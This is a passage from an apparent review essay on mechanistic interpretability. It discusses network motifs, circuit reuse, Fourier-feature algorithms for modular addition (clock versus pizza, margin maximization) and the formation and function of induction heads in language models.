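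Preserving the order isn't always enough either. Suppose there are three layers of ten nodes, with arrows between 30% of the pairs in neighbouring layers but only 1% of the pairs that skip a layer. The expected number of feed-forward loops is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.9. A null model that spread the same number of arrows evenly over all forward pairs would predict 8.4, so the real network would seem to have unusually few. A plain network in which each layer connects only to the next can't contain any feed-forward loops, whatever its task, while a transformer can contain many because the residual stream lets each component read what all the earlier ones wrote.

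The share of loops that are coherent needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. If 80% of connections are excitatory and the signs are independent, chance alone makes 61% of loops coherent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2²).

### Attempts to study motifs in artificial networks

In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) counted motifs in a small network with 31 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and four outputs. Each layer was fully connected to the next. They trained the network on two artificial datasets, one with a branching hierarchy and the other with four separate clusters, and tried three ways of choosing the random starting weights. After training, they treated connections with weights near zero as absent and searched for over-represented patterns of four and six nodes.

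Zambra and colleagues found that the same two four-node patterns stood out whichever starting weights they used. One was the diamond, which is also common in the networks of proteins that carry signals inside cells. They suggested that the trained networks and these protein networks might process information in similar ways.

But the architecture alone creates many diamonds. If every connection counts, this network contains 62,500 before training begins (31 × 190 × 10 in the first three layers and 20 × 45 × 4 in the last three). A shuffle that ignores layers would also create connections that skip a layer, which the real network can't have. Two of the three starting schemes already showed the two patterns clearly before training, and Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their motifs may come from the initial topology and not from any role in processing information. They propose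 starting from networks in which other, rarer patterns dominate and testing whether training removes them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, studied what motifs do rather than how often they occur. They analysed 882,000 motifs, concentrating on coherent and incoherent loops. Zhang explains in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that the control was a *collider*, a feed-forward loop with one arrow missing, so that two nodes act on a third but not on each other.

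Networks dominated by coherent loops tended to learn the steepest parts of the problem first and the rest later. Networks dominated by incoherent loops learned more evenly and were more robust to noise, both during training and afterwards. Part of the reason may be that incoherent loops pass on less noise from X. Suppose that, in a linear circuit, X acts on Z with strength 1 and on Y with strength 0.5, while Y acts on Z with strength 0.5 or −0.5. A change of 1 in X then changes Z by 1.25 in the coherent loop but only 0.75 in the incoherent one. The incoherent loop also passes on less of the signal, so this can't fully explain the advantage.

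The collider makes this a better test of function than counting motifs. However, an advantage for incoherent loops doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. *Functional building blocks of neural networks* reports that building different mixtures of 13 motifs into recurrent networks can make them either more robust or more flexible, but it has the same limitation.

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, lists what researchers should specify when they make a claim about motifs in a transformer: which components are the nodes, how they turn positive and negative effects into edges, which prompts and null model they used, and what behaviour the graph is supposed to predict. A null model for motifs should preserve the density of connections and the order of the layers.

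The paper's suggested first study uses attention heads as nodes. The arrows come from *patching*, in which researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on another input and measure the effect. The null model preserves the density of connections between each pair of layers, which would deal with the three-layer example above. A proposed graph statistic fails if it doesn't differ from the null model, or if it predicts behaviour no better than counting components. The paper reports no transformer experiments, so these are standards for future work. They seem sensible, particularly because the paper warns that the choice of prompts, threshold or null model can change the answer.

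The choice of edges also determines which patterns a graph can contain. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin connect features that are active together. They use 16,384 features for each MLP layer of Google's Gemma 3 and measure co-activation over a million tokens of text. Co-activation has no direction, so such a graph can't distinguish a feed-forward loop from a cycle.

### Do the same components recur?

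Motif counts treat nodes as interchangeable, but researchers can also test whether a model uses the same components each time it does a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored each unit's importance and selected the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

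They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. Each cell gives two figures, one for each scoring method.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

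If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the units, almost no unit would appear in half of them, and the first row would be close to zero. Chance therefore doesn't explain the reuse of heads and MLP blocks. But the second row compares against another task's circuit, and by that measure these larger components are hardly specific to their task. Six circuits from Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such components seem to recur mostly because almost every task depends on them.

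Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers removed only the components that distinguished its circuit from another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activity with a large set of learned, rarely active features. In Gemma-2-2B, these features behaved much like single neurons, although they might have been expected to be both consistent and specific.

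### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits can also differ because of the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia language models a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, followed by other tokens and then A B C again, the model had to predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control. They searched three times per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

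The models appear to process rare and common tokens in much the same way, even though the circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rarer tokens. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activity between bands also made no reliable difference. Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference in processing *phantom specialization*.

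A search program can find different circuits in the same model when the model has several routes for the same information. Suppose the output depends on connection A and on either B or C, which carry the same signal. The program tests connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. If it tests B before C, it removes B because C still works, and then has to keep C. If it tests C first, it removes C and keeps B. The two resulting circuits share only connection A.

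Makou and colleagues compare the band-specific connections to spandrels, although these connections are by-products of the researchers' search rather than of how the network grew or learned. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In these models, the method did find circuits that differed in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task. The team did not test for specialization at particular token positions or among features within a component.

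A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. In the copying task, measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components than when they kept only the selected connections.

### Shared concepts in different places

Comparing separately trained models also requires deciding what should match. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and import statements.

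For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many ways and kept the neurons that were active for every prompt. He then removed the neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual role, for example inside a comment. The share of neurons left measures how much of a model's circuitry is specific to the concept itself.

The concepts ranked fairly similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But in both languages, the concept-specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the same concepts universally receive circuits, but that models differ in where and how they process them.

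Both models also had two to three times as much of this circuitry for Rust as for Python. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes keywords such as "for" and "if" less ambiguous. This kind of explanation is useful because it relies on a property of the data, which someone could measure in a third programming language before looking inside any model.

The conclusion about universality is stronger than the evidence. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in architecture, training data and starting weights, so it can't identify which of these differences changed the circuits' location. With correlations around 0.65, the models also differ considerably in the concepts themselves. A neuron counted as active if its output exceeded 0.5 in absolute value, the strictest of the three thresholds tried and the only one at which the patterns appeared. Models can differ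 in the typical size of their activations, so a fixed threshold might account for some of the difference in location. The measure shows which concepts have their own neurons, but it doesn't establish that the two models compute with them in the same way.

### Dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*) trained recurrent networks on many related tasks, such as responding towards a remembered direction or away from it. They looked for *dynamical motifs*, which are recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time that each carry out a particular computation. One network can use the same motif in several tasks.

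One example is a *ring attractor*, a closed loop of activity states, each of which sustains itself. Each state can represent one direction, so the network remembers a direction by staying in the corresponding state. Networks reused the same ring for tasks that required this kind of memory, even if the responses that followed were different. They could then learn a new task quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had.

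These motifs need no particular wiring pattern, and different motifs sometimes shared units. When the researchers restricted activity to positive values, separate clusters of units carried out the motifs. Disabling one of these clusters mainly impaired the tasks that relied on its motif. This fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that non-negative firing makes neurons more likely to specialize.

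A plausible explanation for the reuse is that the tasks share steps, such as remembering a direction. Researchers can test this by changing the training set. If no task requires a network to remember a continuous circular quantity, a ring attractor for that purpose should not appear. If a task does require such memory, a ring attractor is less certain to appear, since Qian and Pehlevan's networks could store a number either in a self-sustaining state or in a precisely timed sequence.

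## Modular addition: a learned algorithm with a mathematical derivation

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo's networks stored directions, which are naturally circular, on a ring. Small networks trained on *modular addition* also arrange their inputs in circles, although these inputs are arbitrary symbols. The task is to add two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers have worked out in detail how some of these networks get the answer, and have proved that a closely related solution is optimal for one kind of network.

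### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with *p* = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They found that the network had learned the following algorithm:

- For a few whole numbers *k*, called *frequencies*, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. This places the *p* numbers around a circle.
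- It multiplies these values to add the angles, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
- It gives each possible answer *c* a score, which apart from the weight on each frequency is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where Σ sums over the frequencies. When *p* is prime, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if *c* is the correct answer. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer is 1:

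| *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | With *k* = 1 and 2 | With *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

Frequencies *k* and *p* − *k* give the same cosine, so there are only three different frequencies for *p* = 7 and 56 for *p* = 113.

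One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but the margin is tiny when *p* is large. For *p* = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 MLP neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

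Four more networks, trained from different seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. This is expected because renumbering the inputs (for instance, doubling every number modulo 113) leaves the addition rule unchanged but turns each frequency into another. No frequency therefore suits the task better than any other, and chance determines which ones a network uses.

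Researchers call these cosine and sine representations *Fourier features*. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also learn a sparse set of these features.

### Matrices instead of angles

Chughtai and colleagues extended the algorithm to other *groups*. Roughly, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrix for *a* is a rotation by 2π*ka*/*p*, and each frequency *k* gives a different representation.

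According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. To score a candidate *c*, it multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and adds up the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is correct, because the matrices then cancel out. For a rotation by θ, the diagonal adds up to 2 cos θ, so in modular addition the total is twice the cosine score.

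The network they analysed most closely had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. It used only two of the six non-trivial basic representations. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is 1 or −1, depending on whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The network learned the 1 or −1 representation around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the matrix representation only around epoch 50,000. Together, the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.

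Other networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, so the results support only the weak form of universality. But the weak form is informative here, because mathematicians can list all the basic representations of a group before training. A researcher then only has to check which ones a given network uses.

This assumes that the algorithm is the right one. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues interpreted networks trained on rearrangements differently, in terms of *cosets*. A coset here is a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. If one rearrangement does that and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combination moves object 1 to place 5. Enough such facts identify the answer without any matrix multiplication. Researchers can evidently disagree about the algorithm even when a network has a single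 hidden layer and they can inspect every weight.

### The clock and the pizza

A more direct challenge to universality came from modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the *clock*. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant, with *p* = 59, the network still learned to add perfectly, but it seemed to use a different algorithm, which they call the *pizza*.

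The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*, which adds a factor to the score:

pizza score(*c*) = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

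Here are the scores of the correct answer for the four pairs that add up to 1 when *p* = 7 and *k* = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm is less reliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using more frequencies, each with its own circle, helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

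The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs of each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The two inputs also affected the output symmetrically, as they should if the network averages them. On a scale where 100% means small changes to either input have matching effects, the constant-attention network scored 99% and an ordinary one scored 33%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary. The networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. The task stayed the same throughout, so on this account the architecture determines the algorithm. But many networks fit neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed their inputs on nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some networks used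 lines or three-dimensional curves instead, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Two algorithms or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They group the neurons by frequency and record each neuron's total input for each of the 59² = 3,481 pairs. Within a group, each pair becomes a point, and they study the shape of this cloud of points instead of interpreting the neurons one at a time.

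Their theorem assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives

cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the cloud is a flat disc, the same shape that the pizza's midpoints form. If they are independent, it is a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with one angle for *a* and another for *b*. The clock's circle can't occur at this stage under these assumptions.

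Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then estimated the offsets in hundreds of trained networks. The offsets were mostly close to equal with both constant and ordinary attention, which gives a disc. Even in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the cloud examined. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, without adding them, formed a torus. Since the disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks use variants of one solution and that universality may hold after all.

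This is good evidence that the clock networks have more in common with the pizza algorithm than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the networks aren't identical. The offsets differed slightly but significantly between the two kinds of attention, and the symmetry measure still separated them strongly. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contained the product terms that the clock algorithm requires.

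The shared solution is also very broad. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define it as a map from a torus to a circle, which takes two angles to their sum. Any network that places its inputs on circles and adds correctly has to compute some version of that map. Whether there are one or two algorithms therefore depends partly on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes. Makou and colleagues had a firmer basis for treating different circuits in language models as one mechanism, because they could swap parts between circuits without changing the result. The clock and pizza study covers only modular addition, with *p* = 59.

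### Why each neuron has one frequency

None of this explains why networks learn Fourier features. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them by maximizing the *margin*, the smallest gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer over all pairs of inputs. A network could widen every gap by scaling up its weights, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size.

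Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer and no constant offsets, and each neuron squares its input. A neuron contributes (*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² × *w*(*c*) to the score of *c*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are lists of weights.
- The data contain all *p*² pairs, and *p* is a prime greater than 2.
- There are at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons.
- The size of the weights is the *L*₂,₃ norm. To compute it, take the length of each neuron's full list of weights, cube the lengths, add them up and take the cube root.

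Under these assumptions, in every network with the largest possible margin, the *u*, *v* and *w* of each active neuron are cosine waves with the same frequency and height, and the phase of *w* is the sum of the phases of *u* and *v*. In every such network, each of the (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies also appears in at least one neuron.

Squaring lets the network multiply, because (*x* + *y*)² contains the term 2*xy*. Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the gap is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the strengths of *u*, *v* and *w* at that frequency. This sum is largest when the neuron uses a single frequency, because the limit on the neuron's size applies to the squares of the strengths. If the neuron divides the allowed total equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor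 of 2.83, so the sum drops to 71% of what one frequency would give.

Using every frequency makes all the gaps equal. This maximizes the margin, because the margin depends only on the smallest gap and the average gap is the same whichever frequencies the network uses. In the example with *p* = 7, the smallest gap per frequency is 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three. For *p* = 113, it is about 0.0015 with one frequency, 0.48 with the five that the transformer used (at equal weights), and 1.01 with all 56.

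The theorem rules out some networks that give correct answers. Morwani and colleagues describe one that memorizes every sum, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. It has no preference for particular frequencies, but even with its weights balanced as well as possible, its margin for *p* = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum.

The same approach predicts different features for different tasks. For many groups, it predicts that each neuron uses one representation. For *sparse parity*, where the answer is the product of a few chosen inputs, each 1 or −1, it predicts equal-sized weights on the chosen inputs and zero weights on the others. Trained networks matched both predictions.

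### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem and the transformers that prompted it differ most clearly in the number of frequencies. The table includes a network with *ReLU* neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones.

| Network | Penalty on weights | Frequencies in each neuron | Frequencies in the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum in the theorem | *L*₂,₃ norm | Exactly one | All |
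| Squaring network, *p* = 71 | *L*₂,₃ norm | Almost exactly one | All 35 |
| ReLU network, *p* = 71 | Ordinary *L*₂ norm | Mostly one | All 35 |
| Transformers, *p* = 113 | Ordinary weight decay | Mostly one | 3 to 5 of 56 |

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast in earlier work between one-layer MLPs, which learned every frequency, and one-layer transformers, which learned far fewer. A similar difference appears for the group of permutations of five objects, where the theorem predicts all six non-trivial representations but the ReLU network analysed by Chughtai and colleagues used two.

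The choice of norm may explain part of the difference. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron makes its output eight times as large, and the cubes in the *L*₂,₃ norm also grow eightfold. One large neuron therefore incurs the same penalty as several small ones with the same total output. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, which grow only fourfold, so it would favour a few large neurons. Doubling the input and output weights of a ReLU neuron makes its output four times as large, so ordinary weight decay favours neither option and the network can use all the frequencies without a larger penalty. A transformer multiplies its input by more layers of weights, so weight decay should again favour concentrating the weights in a few frequencies.

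This is only a rough argument, but researchers could test it by training the same transformer with different penalties and counting the frequencies it uses. The theorem also doesn't determine whether a transformer should use the clock or the pizza algorithm, because the network it describes has no attention.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Morwani and colleagues connect the theorem to training through an earlier result. In the limit as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimize the penalized loss have the largest possible margin. As with the equal sex ratio, this describes only the end state and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches it.

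The known guarantees about training are weaker. For networks of this general type, if the loss becomes low enough, the weights tend towards a solution that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that solution may not have the largest possible margin. One proof shows that training does reach the largest possible margin in infinitely wide networks, but it covers only networks whose output quadruples when all weights double, which excludes the squaring network.

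With 500 neurons and *p* = 71, the squaring network's margin approached the theoretical maximum over 40,000 steps. Morwani and colleagues had to raise the learning rate from 0.05 to 51.2 because the slope of the loss becomes extremely small late in training.

The features may also form for a different reason. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains their emergence in two-layer networks by a *lottery ticket* mechanism, in which some parts of a network happen to start with favourable random weights. A small head start could grow because three strengths are multiplied together. If the three are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its square early in training. A frequency that starts at a strength of 0.11 would then reach 11 by the time one that starts at 0.10 reaches 1.

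Each neuron would end up with one dominant frequency, and hundreds of neurons with random starting weights would probably cover all the frequencies. These are the two main features the theorem predicts, but they could form long before the network nears its maximum margin. So the match between the theorem and the trained weights isn't enough to show that margin maximization caused these features.

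The transformers of Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence that the size of the weights matters. Their main network memorized its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but didn't begin to add new pairs correctly until roughly epoch 10,000, a delay known as *grokking*. (*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking becomes weaker when the network has to add more numbers.) Between these points, removing the key frequencies harmed performance more and more, even on the training pairs, so the Fourier algorithm was gradually replacing memorization. The sum of the squared weights fell over the same period.

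The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. This is consistent with an optimality explanation, because memorization and the Fourier algorithm both fit the training pairs, but the Fourier algorithm does so with smaller weights. However, it shows only that the penalty pushes the network towards a solution with smaller weights. Some other solution could have even smaller weights than the Fourier algorithm.

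## Induction heads in language models: mechanism, function and why they form

Induction heads form in ordinary language models, trained on text that nobody arranged to produce them, whereas the networks that learned modular addition had a single task that researchers chose for its mathematics. Researchers have explained induction heads by the benefit of copying, a mathematical optimum, the limits of shallower networks, the statistics of text and the course of training. These explanations mostly concern different facts about the heads, so they conflict less than they seem to.

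### The circuit, step by step

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr" again. Call "Dr" A and "Okafor" B, so the model has read A B … A and has to predict the next token. The circuit works like this:

- In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position, it adds A's identity to the residual stream, which now contains both "this is B" and "A came just before".
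- In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that contain "A came just before". B's position has such a key, so the head attends to it.
- The head's value at that position carries B's own identity. The head copies this to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. Until the first layer has added A's identity to B's position, nothing there indicates that A came before it. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, heads more crudely raised the probability of tokens that had appeared anywhere earlier in the text.

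The match also has to be strong, because the softmax gives every position some attention. If B's position scores 6 and the other 100 positions score 0, B receives 80% of the attention. With 1,000 other positions it receives 29%, so the same head copies less reliably in a longer text.

Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English could not help predict these sequences, yet the heads attended to earlier copies of the tokens that were about to come next. The weights also fitted the explanation. The part that compares tokens favoured identical ones, and the part that produces the output raised the score of whichever token the head attended to. If the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the first token and did nothing.

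### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether the same heads account for *in-context learning* in larger models. They defined this as a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't reliably work out the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they identified induction heads by the heads' behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens.

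In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning rose in the same window, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 *nats* (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Olsson and colleagues called this transition a *phase change*. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

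Some predictions also got worse after the phase change, as one would expect if the model had started copying. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and the model predicted "Potter" less well than it had before the change.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to test whether the heads cause in-context learning, since timing alone can't establish this. They let each head mix a position's key with the key of the position before it, in a learned proportion. This *smeared key* lets a single layer match on the preceding token, so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

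The most direct evidence comes from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
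| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In a model without MLPs, in-context learning has to be a sum of contributions from attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that in a model with MLPs, it could also come from interactions between the MLPs and the heads, which makes ablations harder to interpret. The researchers trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. In larger models, other heads that combine information across layers might form during the same period of training as induction heads and account for much of the in-context learning.

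Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy exact tokens. One attended to the matching word in another language when the text repeated a passage in translation. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that fitted the same template as the current one, even when the words differed. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they are few.

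### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

"In-context learning" has a second meaning, *few-shot learning*, in which the prompt contains a few examples of a task and the model has to apply it to a new case. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it should produce "late". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "late" hasn't appeared in the prompt.

Two research groups independently found attention heads that seem better suited to such tasks. The output of these heads contains a compact representation of the task, called a *function vector*. Adding this vector to a model's activity can make the model perform the task even if the prompt has no examples.

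Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They selected the top 2% of heads for each mechanism.

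In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Simply removing the induction heads therefore also removes some heads that partly work as function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed one group while keeping the top heads of the other:

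| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the loss difference used by Olsson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger of the two, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | A substantial fall | The smaller of the two |

In larger models, the two groups differed more in their effect on few-shot accuracy and less in their effect on the loss difference. In the smallest model, their effects on few-shot accuracy were similar, which may help explain why earlier work on small models credited induction heads with few-shot learning.

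The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias. The bias can't easily explain all the results, because the ranking reverses on the other measure.

The evidence supports the view that induction heads in large models improve predictions when a text repeats or continues an earlier pattern. "In-context learning" is too broad a name for this function. Olsson and colleagues' own data also support the narrower description. After the phase change, a two-layer model had about the same loss difference as one with 13 billion parameters, so this measure can't be capturing the few-shot abilities that distinguish large models from tiny ones.

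Induction heads may still help models develop few-shot learning during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none did the reverse. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Ablating induction heads in a fully trained model can't test this, because they would already have had their effect. Researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appeared.

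### The best predictor for an unknown Markov chain

If the heads' function is to exploit patterns in the preceding text, their performance can be compared with the best that any mechanism could achieve. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used data for which this optimum is known. The data came from *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly chosen chain, so a network couldn't store the probabilities in its weights and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

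Suppose that there are *k* symbols and that, before the sequence starts, every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The best estimate of the probability that symbol *j* comes next is

P(*j*) = (*c*ⱼ + 1)/(*N* + *k*)

where *c*ⱼ is how often *j* has followed the current symbol so far and *N* is the total number of transitions from that symbol. The uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen each transition once. With three symbols and counts of 3, 1 and 0, *N* is 4, so the first symbol gets (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 4/7.

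| Earlier transitions from the current symbol | Raw shares | Best estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |

Two-layer attention-only transformers trained on such sequences developed *statistical induction heads*. Such a head attends to every symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, rather than relying on a single occurrence. If it attends equally to four positions and three contain the same symbol, its output gives that symbol a weight of three-quarters. Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers with one head each can compute these raw proportions.

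The raw shares aren't quite optimal. After counts of 3, 1 and 0, they would give the third symbol zero probability, and the loss would be infinite if that symbol occurred. The gap between the raw shares and the optimal prediction shrinks as the sequence gets longer, and the trained networks came close to the best possible performance.

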